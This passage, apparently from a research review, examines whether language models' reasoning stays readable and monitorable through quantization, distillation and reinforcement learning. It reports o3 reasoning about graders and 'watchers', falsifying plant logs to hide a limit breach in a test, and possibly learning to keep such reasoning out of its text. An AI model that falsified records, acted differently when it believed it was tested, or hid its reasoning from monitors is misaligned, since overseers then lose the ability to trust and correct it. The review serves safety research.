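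Wang and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate explanations for coherence and trustworthiness, and quantization lowered the ratings by up to 8.5%. Language models acting as judges did not reliably agree with the human raters. Coherence is related to legibility, but the study used short explanations from chat models rather than the long reasoning that models learn to write through RL. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a monitor reading that long reasoning catches misbehaviour as often in a quantized model as in the original.

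## What distillation passes on from one model to another

Quantization is meant to change a finished model as little as possible, whereas distillation produces a second model, the student, which has often had its own pretraining. The student could therefore be readable because of its teacher or because of that pretraining.

### Probabilities, reasoning and internal states

In the oldest kind of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher gives token $i$ a score $f_i$, and a temperature $T$ controls how sharply the scores turn into probabilities:

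$$p_i = \frac{\exp(f_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j/T)}$$

Suppose three tokens score 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At a temperature of 2, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which gives the student more information about the tokens that the teacher scores lower. Training reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's. This objective doesn't compare the two models' intermediate layers, but it can still transfer a style of reasoning, because a model's probabilities determine what it writes.

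Developers can also train the student on the teacher's written reasoning, as DeepSeek did with R1 and the R1-Distill models. This passes on legibility, or the lack of it, most directly. Monitorability is less certain to transfer, because a student may learn to write the reasoning without relying on it.

On-policy distillation combines the two. The student writes its own reasoning, and the teacher supplies probabilities for every token. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye et al., 2026) lists Qwen3 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way.

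The remaining option is to train the student on the teacher's internal states. CODI does this within one model, by training the internal states of its wordless mode to be closer to those of its verbal mode. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) targets particular circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together, and rewards the student when their activations resemble the teacher's. Only distillation on internal states directly favours keeping the teacher's internal organisation. However, *Circuit Distillation* measures similarity with centred kernel alignment, which gives the same score if the activations are rotated, so the teacher's dictionary might not fit the student even if the student scores perfectly.

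### Which components the student keeps

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a 6-layer student trained both to match GPT-2's probabilities and to predict text. They gave both models number sequences embedded in filler, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and measured how much higher each model scored the correct next number than the last number shown. They then disabled attention heads and MLPs in turn, and selected those whose removal reduced this gap by at least 20%. With only the selected components working, each model retained about 80% of the gap. With those components disabled, each model scored the last number shown slightly higher than the correct one.

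| Component in the teacher | In the student | Preference lost without it (teacher, student) |
|---|---|---|
| Head that detects the numbers | Kept | 33%, 88% |
| Head that moves them to the end of the text | Kept | 42%, 73% |
| Head that helps find the next number | Kept | 35%, 78% |
| Head that detects repeated items | Dropped | 28%, none |
| MLPs 9 and 10, which compute the next number | Merged into MLP 4 | Not compared |
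| MLP 8, which favours repeating the last number | Dropped | Not compared |

The logit lens works on both models: the right number emerges at layers 9 and 10 in the teacher and at layer 4 in the student, about the same relative depth. The student's circuit is smaller, so it should be easier to trace, but it has less redundancy. Across three pairs of models, disabling a component hurt the student's performance 2.6 to 4 times as much as the teacher's on average.

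DistilGPT2 very probably started as a copy of some of GPT-2's layers. The three heads that the student kept are numbers 4, 11 and 1 within their layers in both models. Heads have no natural order, so a student that started from random weights would match on all three only about once in 1,728 times. If DistilGPT2 did start as a copy, the heads survived because the developers copied their weights, not because matching probabilities recreated the teacher's circuit, and the "dropped" head may simply have been in a layer they left out. The largest pair in the study has the same problem, because its student, Minitron 4B, is Llama 3.1 8B with some layers removed, trained afterwards to match a teacher's probabilities.

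Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how closely a student's computation follows its teacher's. They match each teacher component $c_T$ to the most similar student component $c_S$ and average over the set of pairs $M$:

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,\,c_S)\in M} S(c_T,c_S)\,\big(1-|I_T(c_T)-I_S(c_S)|\big)$$

$S$ is the similarity of the two components' activations, and $I$ is a component's influence on the task, from 0 to 1. DistilGPT2 scores 0.95 on the number task. It also scores 0.92 on the task of identifying who receives an object in a sentence, even though GPT-2 can do this task and DistilGPT2 can't. Two components that both have no influence on the task count as agreeing perfectly, which may be why the second score is so high. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the student has kept a working mechanism.

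Training a student to match its teacher's outputs seems to make it use the input more as the teacher does. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that distilled students depend on fewer interactions (joint effects of several input words) than students trained without a teacher, and share more of the important ones with their teachers. In *What Do Students Learn?* (2026), which studies image classifiers, students used about 60 features per image and the teacher 59, compared with 71 for models trained without a teacher. Neither result shows that the student's features point in the same directions as the teacher's.

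### Shared features without distillation

Models can also resemble each other without any distillation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved dictionaries between models of different sizes within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They fitted two affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a fixed vector. One goes up from the small model to the large one, and the other comes back down:

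$$T_\uparrow(h) = P_\uparrow h + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h) = P_\downarrow h + b_\downarrow$$

Training brings each mapped activation close to the other model's activation on the same text. It also penalises the maps when an activation mapped up and back down doesn't return to its original value.

To test the maps, Chen and colleagues started a computation in one model and finished it in the other. When the early layers of GPT-2 Small fed the later layers of GPT-2 Medium, the prediction loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium model alone. The later layers of the larger model could therefore use the smaller model's activations, but the combination did no better than the smaller model.

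The same maps turn a dictionary for the small model into one for the large model. An activation goes down, through the old dictionary, and back up. Since every step except the selection of active features is affine, this is equivalent to a new dictionary with the weights

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}}$$

and adjusted offsets. Between the two Gemma models, such dictionaries left 21 to 42% of the variance unexplained, which is much worse than a dictionary trained on the larger model. Part of the reason is width. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 Medium has 1,024, so a converted dictionary can only find and write features within a 768-dimensional part of the larger space. It is still a useful starting point. On the Pythia pair, training from a converted dictionary reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less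 computation than training from scratch.

Some features transfer better than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to change their content but keep their structure, for example from buying apples, bananas and pears to fostering cats, dogs and fish. Features that stayed active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well. Features tied to content tended to transfer either well or badly. The larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for more specific concepts.

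*Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google used distillation to train both models in the Gemma pair, so that pair can't show what happens without it. The Pythia and GPT-2 pairs can show this, and the models within each of these pairs share training data, tokens and general design, which seems to be enough to produce many matching features. A student trained on similar text would probably share many features with its teacher even if distillation transferred none of them.

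A narrower student can also represent fewer features. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) estimates that Pythia-410M, with 1,024 dimensions, would need between 1,065 and 1,186 to represent its features without interference. Most of those features matter little, so a student could lose about 25,000 of the least important and be only slightly less accurate, but a researcher who needed one of them would not find it in the student.

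### Old directions behind new reasoning habits

Models trained on R1's reasoning stop partway through a solution, write "Wait", and try another approach, which their base models rarely do. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the source of this backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

They collected 300 reasoning traces from the distilled model, used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked, and ran the traces through both models. For each model, they then computed a direction at layer 10 of 32:

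$$v = \text{mean activation shortly before backtracking} - \text{mean activation overall}$$

The first average covers tokens 8 to 13 places before each backtrack, usually the start of the previous sentence, so the direction doesn't simply represent the word "Wait".

Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as much as adding the distilled model's own direction did. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack. Training on reasoning traces made a direction already present in the base model cause backtracking, much as chat tuning made existing directions control refusal.

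The logit lens would not have identified this direction, because the direction doesn't raise the scores of "wait" or "but". It would also be an unreliable way to predict backtracking, because it is active in much of the text, including where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Even random noise made "Wait" somewhat more common. Ward and colleagues studied only one distilled model and think they have found one of several signals behind backtracking.

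Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, reach a seemingly different conclusion. They trained crosscoders on Qwen base models and the versions distilled from R1, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and measured how far each feature belonged to the distilled model:

$$\text{NRN}_j = \frac{\|d_j^{\text{distilled}}\|_1}{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_1 + \|d_j^{\text{distilled}}\|_1}$$

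A feature that the base and distilled models share equally scores 0.5, and one found only in the distilled model scores 1. Most features scored close to 0.5, but some of the highest-scoring ones responded to self-correction or to checking an answer. Removing features that were more specific to the distilled model and active on "Wait" made the distilled model much less likely to write the word, but hardly affected the base model. Adding a single feature's direction made the distilled model deliberate at length over 5 − 1.

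Baek and Tegmark conclude that distilled models have reasoning directions of their own. But their crosscoder uses the penalty that Minder and colleagues showed can make shared features look unique to one model. The removal test doesn't settle whether the directions are new, since removing an old direction that had gained a new effect would give the same result. Neither study examined the teacher, R1, so both show how a student differs from its base model but provide little evidence of what it shares with its teacher.

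*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compares a student model with its teacher. It reports that after a small Llama model trained on the reasoning of a distilled Qwen model, the two models concentrated their attention on more of the same sentences. However, both were reading the teacher's text, which the student had not learned to predict before this training.

### Inheriting a style of reasoning

Developers often fine-tune a model on reasoning from an earlier model before they start outcome-based RL. RL can only reinforce attempts the model makes, so it starts with whatever style the model has already learned. If wording doesn't affect the reward, that inherited style may last. Both plain English and odd vocabulary like that of OpenAI's o3 could survive this way, possibly for several generations of models. A new model's legible reasoning is therefore weak evidence that RL preserves legibility,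 because the model may have started from unusually clean text.

The first step of this argument has good support. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared solutions to competition mathematics problems and found that the distilled model often wrote words like "wait" and "maybe", while DAPO-32B, which had learned to reason through RL alone, almost never did.

Yu and colleagues tracked whether a style inherited from a teacher model persisted through a second stage of training. They fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with RL, then continued with on-policy distillation from the same teacher. The fine-tuning made features for "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But" less active, and one for laying out a plan more active. It also changed features for mathematical notation and the conversation format. More than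 half of the total change was of a kind that on-policy distillation alone did not produce. This portion largely persisted through the second stage, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between its patterns before and after, compared with zero for a random change.

This is an easy test of persistence, because the second stage used the same teacher that had supplied the style. A long RL run might erase that style. Laboratories seldom publish which reasoning they use to start training a new model, or how they filter it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which one copy of a base model learns from legible reasoning, another learns from odd reasoning, and both then go through the same RL run.

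Comparing the legibility of existing teachers and students doesn't help much either. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, gave R1 an average illegibility score of 4.30 and its distilled students about 3.3, where higher is worse, which suggests that the students write more clearly. But *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the R1 test through a different hosting company and got 2.30, which would make R1 clearer than its students.

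A student can also copy the style of its teacher's reasoning without reasoning well. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports that small distilled models sometimes repeat themselves or keep reflecting until they fail to give an answer. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the source of such passages by comparing the probabilities that the teacher and the student before distillation give to each step. If the teacher's probability is much higher, the step probably came from distillation.

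### Whether weaker models can use the reasoning

A trace can look clear and still omit steps that a weaker reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, using about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They showed a weak model the beginning of a correct trace, let it finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer beginnings. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B. If $\mu(x)$ is their accuracy after seeing the first $x$ per cent of the steps, then

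$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x), \qquad X = \{2, 4, \dots, 100\}$$

If a weak model's accuracy rose steadily from 40% to 80% as it received more of the trace, the score would be about 60%.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 in transfer utility. Kimi K2 Thinking came first. Across all the models, accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39. Longer traces scored better, but the ranking stayed similar both when Roytburg and colleagues corrected for length and when they used only the part of each trace before the answer appeared.

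R1 came third and its student, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, came tenth, although the student solved nearly as many problems (68%, compared with 70%). Training on R1's text evidently did not make the student as useful to weaker readers as R1. The student's traces are shorter, so it may be skipping steps that R1 writes out. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses a similar test to choose training data, since a particular student may be unable to use a correct solution from a strong teacher.

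When Phi-3-Mini acted as a monitor and checked mathematics solutions for errors, it also raised fewer false alarms for models with higher transfer utility. Transfer utility correlated with precision, the share of flagged solutions that were wrong, at 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On science questions, the relationship disappeared after a correction for length, probably because Phi-3-Mini lacked the necessary facts. These tests measure whether a small model can find mistakes rather than signs of cheating, and human readers might rank the traces differently.

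### Copying text or copying computation

Yu and colleagues tested whether a teacher's internal features reach the student by training crosscoders on three models at once: the student before on-policy distillation, the student afterwards, and a teacher. They used BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty. The student was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the three teachers were an RL-trained version of that student and two models with 7 billion parameters.

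The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that belonged mainly to them, and distillation did not make any of these shared with the student. The student's share of them, measured by the length of their directions, was 0.19 both before and after distillation. No new features appeared in the student.

Distillation changed how often the student used its existing features, but only slightly. In all three cases, more than 98% of the frequently used features changed in frequency by at most 20%. The largest changes closely matched the differences between the teacher and the original student. With the RL-trained teacher, for example, a feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often in the student, and it was 34% less active in the teacher than in the original student.

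This student had already trained on R1's reasoning, so it could have gained new features then. The experiment with the Qwen3 base model avoids this problem, and neither stage added features there either. But Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on solutions from a separate, stronger model produced many new features, so their result may not hold for a base model trained directly on R1's output.

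To write like its teacher, a student has to use its own features differently, and this can also make it better at solving problems. Yu and colleagues took the changes in feature activity that came from fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions and added them to a student that had skipped this step, without altering its weights. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had done both stages. Applying the same changes to shuffled features did not help.

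Distillation seems to preserve readable reasoning mainly because the student learns to copy the teacher's text. Whether the student's internals are readable depends more on its own pretraining, or on layers copied from the teacher before training began. If a teacher reasoned in private shorthand, its student would probably learn the shorthand. A lens might still recover ordinary words from the student's middle layers, as happened with the model that Fang and Marks trained to reason in cipher.

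## Reasoning text that changes its vocabulary during reinforcement learning

A model that learns to reason through outcome-based RL alone starts with only the writing patterns of its base model. Unlike a distilled student, it has no teacher's text to copy.

### R1-Zero, a model with no examples to copy

DeepSeek tried this on a large scale with R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training R1-Zero directly from a base model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers didn't show it any worked reasoning first, because they suspected that human examples would limit the strategies it could discover. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts, with its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program rewarded only correct answers and proper use of the tags.

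The training method compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ attempts, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if the attempt has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. If all 16 attempts use the tags properly and 4 reach the right answer, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

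Training reinforces every token in a correct attempt equally, whether it belongs to the decisive step or is a stray Chinese word. If the stray word doesn't affect the answer, the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out over enough attempts. But any single update can make the word more likely by chance, and nothing in the reward restores the old wording.

The objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, which could in principle keep its text human-like. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, about 25 times over the run, so the penalty could slow a drift in style but could not keep the model close to its starting point.

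As R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its vocabulary changed. A set of ten words including "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent for the first 4,000 steps and became frequent only after step 8,000.

These words are easy to follow, but Guo and colleagues also report that R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. They think this happened because the base model's training data was mostly in those two languages. If so, the model had learned two ways to write each step during pretraining, rather than inventing a new one, and the reward didn't depend on which one it used.

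### What DeepSeek changed for R1

DeepSeek wanted R1 to be readable, so it intervened at several stages. It began by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. During the RL that followed, it added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

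A 200-word chain with 10 words in Chinese would score 0.95 if the target language were English. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate new solutions. It discarded wrong solutions and those whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000. It fine-tuned the base model on these and about 200,000 other examples, then ran another round of RL.

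To measure the effect of the language reward, Guo and colleagues ran RL with and without it on a much smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Without the reward, the model's language became less consistent as training went on, while the reward kept it consistent. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

The scores of the full-sized models might suggest a higher price. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at each stage.

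| Test | R1-Zero | After the first examples | After RL with the language reward | After the second fine-tuning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics competition) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

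R1 scored well below R1-Zero on the Chinese competition and somewhat below it on science. But the two models differed in far more than the language reward. R1 was also trained on general writing tasks and with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The low scores in the second column come from a model that had not yet had any RL. The small experiment is better evidence of how much the language reward lowers performance, and it showed only a slight drop.

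The reward covers only one kind of illegibility, though. It depends on the language of each word, so a string of unrelated English words would get the maximum score.

### An earlier result from school mathematics

OpenAI researchers had already seen solutions become less readable under this kind of reward. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) started with a GPT-4-family model lightly trained on mathematical text, including human-written proofs and derivations. They then trained it with RL on grade-school problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

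The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. The contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the starting model had written them. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from 3,000 and 7,000 steps into the RL run, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. Length may explain some of the decline, since a long solution is hard to check in 45 seconds even when every sentence is clear.

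Kirchner and colleagues also trained a version that had to get the answer right and convince a small verifier model. Its solutions stayed as easy to check as the starting model's, but it solved fewer problems than the version trained for correctness alone, a loss they call a legibility tax.

### Overused words in o3

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, reasons mostly in English, but it often uses words such as "overshadow", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" in ways that are hard to understand. On one chemistry question, it wrote "But vantage illusions parted" between sensible remarks about the shape of a molecule.

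A 2025 paper by Bronson Schoen and others on training models not to scheme (pursue a hidden goal by deception) compared how often words appeared in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text. On the GPQA science questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as on the web. A ratio that large depends partly on how rare the word is in web text. If it appeared there once in ten million words, o3 would be using it about six times in a thousand. The odd words were more common on the science questions than in the paper's own tests for scheming, so they were not just a reaction to being tested for honesty.

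Language mixing has also appeared in OpenAI's models. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, the safety organisation Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentences around them, much as in R1-Zero, and appeared more often when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops.

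A developer can detect both changes automatically by comparing word counts with those in ordinary text or by counting characters from other scripts. The next change is harder to detect this way.

### English words with new meanings

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined versions of o3 saved during RL on capabilities, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to fix a program might wonder whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer. Metagaming isn't harmful in itself, but a model would need it to get around its overseers.

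During this part of training, the share of answers in which o3 wrote that it might be taking an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on the tests for misalignment, although none of the saved versions had trained on those tests. The share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense, as judged by an automated monitor, rose on both the misalignment tests and the engineering tasks.

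Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase in metagaming. In one test, the model runs a treatment plant and can falsify its logs to hide a reading above the permitted limit. Metagaming rose steadily there while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The increase also depended on the model's incentives. The model reasoned more and more about being evaluated as training went on when the instructions said that a high score would block its deployment, but not when they said that a low score would.

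Over the same period, o3's vocabulary for these subjects changed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five of the tests. All four were rare at first but became more common, and a growing share of their uses referred to something outside the test's scenario, such as whoever might be checking the answer or the system that would score it.

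Finding these terms took extensive manual review, whereas "illusions" and "overshadows" had been easy to spot. A sentence about watchers who might check the files is good English, and in many stories it would be true of the characters. To notice the change, a reader has to work out what the word refers to each time and compare its meaning from one version of the model to the next.

Word counts are also a poor measure of changes in how a word is used. Suppose "scoreboard" appears 10 times in 100,000 tokens early in training, and one of those uses refers to the grading of the task. Later it appears 20 times in 100,000 tokens, and 16 refer to the grading. The count has only doubled, which a change of topic could explain, but references to the grading have risen 16-fold.

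Names can also change meaning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested but attributed the test to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that was not involved. In the five tests, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and it seems to use "Redwood" loosely for deception, evaluation or alignment. A monitor that took the name literally would conclude that the model was wrong about who was testing it, when the word may only have meant that this was a test.

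A reader of o3's reasoning can usually tell that the model is thinking about being graded. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that when the model misbehaved, its reasoning did not show why. The transcripts are long and keep returning to the same options, and Schoen says they fit several incompatible explanations of the model's motives.

These five tests are not typical of how people use o3. The researchers chose them for technical reasons, and all of them give a model many opportunities to think about oversight. The shift in meaning may be much weaker in ordinary work. In a sample of recent traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations. In ChatGPT, they confirmed it in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns.

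Metagaming remained common in two tests after later training. Between the last of the saved versions and the released o3, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples in a test with an impossible coding task, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test where a high score blocks deployment. In the log-falsification test, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model may have learned either to behave well for the right reasons or to leave its metagaming out of the text, and that they cannot yet tell which. The count could also fall if the vocabulary shifted again and the monitor no longer recognised the terms.

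### Where the repeated nonsense came from

The released o3 sometimes gets stuck in phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". These loops seem to come mostly from the safety training that followed outcome-based RL, though Schoen at first attributed them to the RL, along with the odd vocabulary. The versions saved before safety training already use "Redwood" and other odd terms heavily, but the repeated phrases are much rarer in them than in the released model.

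That training included supervised examples of reasoning about OpenAI's safety rules, so it acted directly on the reasoning text. Schoen was surprised that these examples seemed to make the text less clean. Fine-tuning could have reinforced the overuse of certain words if the examples came from models that already overused them and nobody filtered those words out, but this is only a guess. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the supervised examples from everything else that happened between the saved versions and the release, and Schoen cautions that it doesn't show that supervised training necessarily damages legibility.

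The loops probably aren't useful. nostalgebraist asked o3 to think about a string of words it often uses until it worked out what they meant. The model tried letter counts and synonyms. Then it wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row, added "(lol)", and tried a simple cipher, without mentioning that it had just produced the kind of text it was trying to explain. Schoen objects that this is weak evidence about how the model uses such words in its own reasoning, because it may treat text in a prompt differently. Schoen agrees that the exact repetitions are almost certainly useless, but disputes that all the odd words are. "Watchers", at least, refers to something that could affect what the model does.

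### Whether meaning drifts by default

Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree about how typical o3 is of reasoning models. Schoen expects outcome-based RL to change the meaning of words unless a developer acts to prevent it. On this view, o3's reasoning before safety training is more like the private notes of someone who has used the same shorthand for years than like an alien language. If a heavily trained model reasons in tidy prose, Schoen suspects that its developer has put pressure on the text, deliberately or not.

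R1-Zero supports this view, since DeepSeek had to take several steps to make its successor's reasoning readable. Meta's report on its Code World Model, which was trained with RL on programming tasks, also supports it. During that training, gibberish usually earned less reward and declined early, but it could increase later, when a few attempts containing it happened to succeed and training reinforced them.

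nostalgebraist considers o3 the exception. Models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other companies write reasoning much closer to ordinary English, and some are more capable than o3 or have probably had more RL. nostalgebraist thinks that legibility at the end of RL depends largely on how the model wrote at the start. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn agrees, and regards o3's odd vocabulary as a flaw in its training that better methods would remove. Later OpenAI models use some of the same vocabulary, but 1a3orn suspects that they learned it from training on o3's reasoning. If so, they are not independent evidence that RL produces such vocabulary.

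1a3orn also examined DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The text became terser as it went on, dropping verbs and spaces. This shorthand saved no tokens, although it might look like the start of a compressed language and DeepSeek penalises long reasoning in this model. "Dog" is one token, while the model's abbreviation "Dg" is two. A passage that took 92 tokens in shorthand took 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full.

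In one transcript from a reasoning model, a Chinese phrase contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People often make this error when they type Chinese by its pronunciation. Language models do not type, so the model was most likely imitating hurried human notes from its pretraining data.

This is good evidence against the idea that RL produces a more efficient language, but Schoen doesn't claim that it does. Words can drift without becoming more efficient, which 1a3orn concedes is a separate possibility but considers unlikely. DeepSeek also rewards V3.2 for keeping to one language, so we can't tell from it what happens without intervention.

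Measurements of R1's legibility conflict. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which compared 14 models, found that among models trained with the same approach, larger ones tended to be less legible, and that legibility fell on harder questions. Jose gave R1-Zero an illegibility score of 4.59, only slightly worse than R1's 4.30. If those scores are right, DeepSeek's remedies achieved little. But in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the re-run through another hosting company, no answer from R1 scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. R1 also solved more of the problems in the re-run. A faulty server could explain the difference, but quantization is an unlikely cause because both companies apparently stored the model's weights at the same 8-bit precision.

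Jose's study also reported that cutting off the reasoning where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%. This could mean that models use text that people can't read, but the cut may also have removed readable steps that came later. And if a badly configured server produced some of the illegible text, the result is weaker evidence of how RL shaped these models.

The evidence for a mild version of Schoen's claim seems fairly strong. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had learned from reasoning that DeepSeek had filtered for readability, and RL still made it mix languages when no reward discouraged this. The model Kirchner and colleagues used had also started from mathematics that people could check, so evidently models that start with readable reasoning do not always keep it. However, neither case involved familiar words taking on new meanings. The evidence for that comes from o3 and related OpenAI models,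 as nostalgebraist would expect.

Clean reasoning is also weak evidence that a developer has put pressure on the text. nostalgebraist once pointed to Anthropic's readable models as a sign that legibility lasts without such pressure, but Anthropic has since disclosed that some of the models' reasoning reached the system that assigned rewards, which weakens the example. Yet OpenAI trained directly on o3's reasoning text and apparently made it less readable, so pressure doesn't reliably produce clean prose. Schoen replies that supervised examples and rewards are different kinds of pressure and may have opposite effects.

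### Controlled training runs

Comparisons between commercial models can't settle this, because developers rarely publish what they did to the reasoning text. In smaller runs, researchers can hold the starting data fixed and change only the reward, or the reverse. Julian H, RohanS and colleagues wrote *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* as a project for the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a research mentoring programme. They argue that monitoring a model's step-by-step reasoning can be central to AI safety only if further gains in capability don't seriously reduce how much of that reasoning people can monitor.

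*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, another controlled study, examined whether a model's reasoning matches its answer, rather than the reasoning's vocabulary. It trained models to play chess, first on examples and then with RL. A model that had learned to name the best move directly became the strongest player, but during RL it developed reasoning inconsistent with the moves it chose. A model that had learned from sequences of several moves played about as well, its reasoning stayed consistent, and its RL run was more stable.

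*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing RL runs with and without written reasoning. Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that the answer depends on the reasoning, or that a separate verifier could reach the same answer from it. A little supervised training before RL can make the answer depend on the reasoning. Both studies support nostalgebraist's view that starting data strongly influences what RL does to reasoning. However, a model's reasoning could fit its answers perfectly and still use words with private meanings.

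### What would count against each view

Schoen's view would be hard to defend if a developer published a complete record of a long outcome-based RL run in which common words kept their meanings and nothing, including rewards, filters and stylistic examples, had acted on the style of the reasoning. Without such a record, readable text is weak evidence against it, because hidden pressure on style could always explain the readability. nostalgebraist therefore objects that a theory attributing unreadable reasoning to RL and readable reasoning to unseen countermeasures is compatible with almost any result.

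The view that o3 is an outlier would be less plausible if another developer's model began with clean reasoning, learned nothing from o3's text, and still came to use words with private meanings as RL continued. 1a3orn could again blame poor training, but Schoen complains that such explanations can account for a result only after it is known. To avoid this objection, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn would need to say before the run what counts as good training.

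Either test would have to track what words refer to. For instance, readers could classify the uses of each common word without knowing which stage of training they came from. A clarity score would not be enough, because "The watchers may check" is equally clear before and after "watchers" comes to mean the people who grade the model.

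## Whether reasoning text stays informative over a reinforcement learning run

Reasoning can become strange to read and still help a monitor predict what a model will do, as o3's use of "watchers" did. It can also lose its connection to the answer while staying in readable English. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on whether RL harms monitoring as inconsistent, but the studies measured different things, so several of them can be right at once.

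### The monitorability score

Several recent studies use tests or scores that OpenAI developed for *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from December 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, which announced that work, counts 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each of them, a second language model serves as the monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of the evaluations, describes three kinds:

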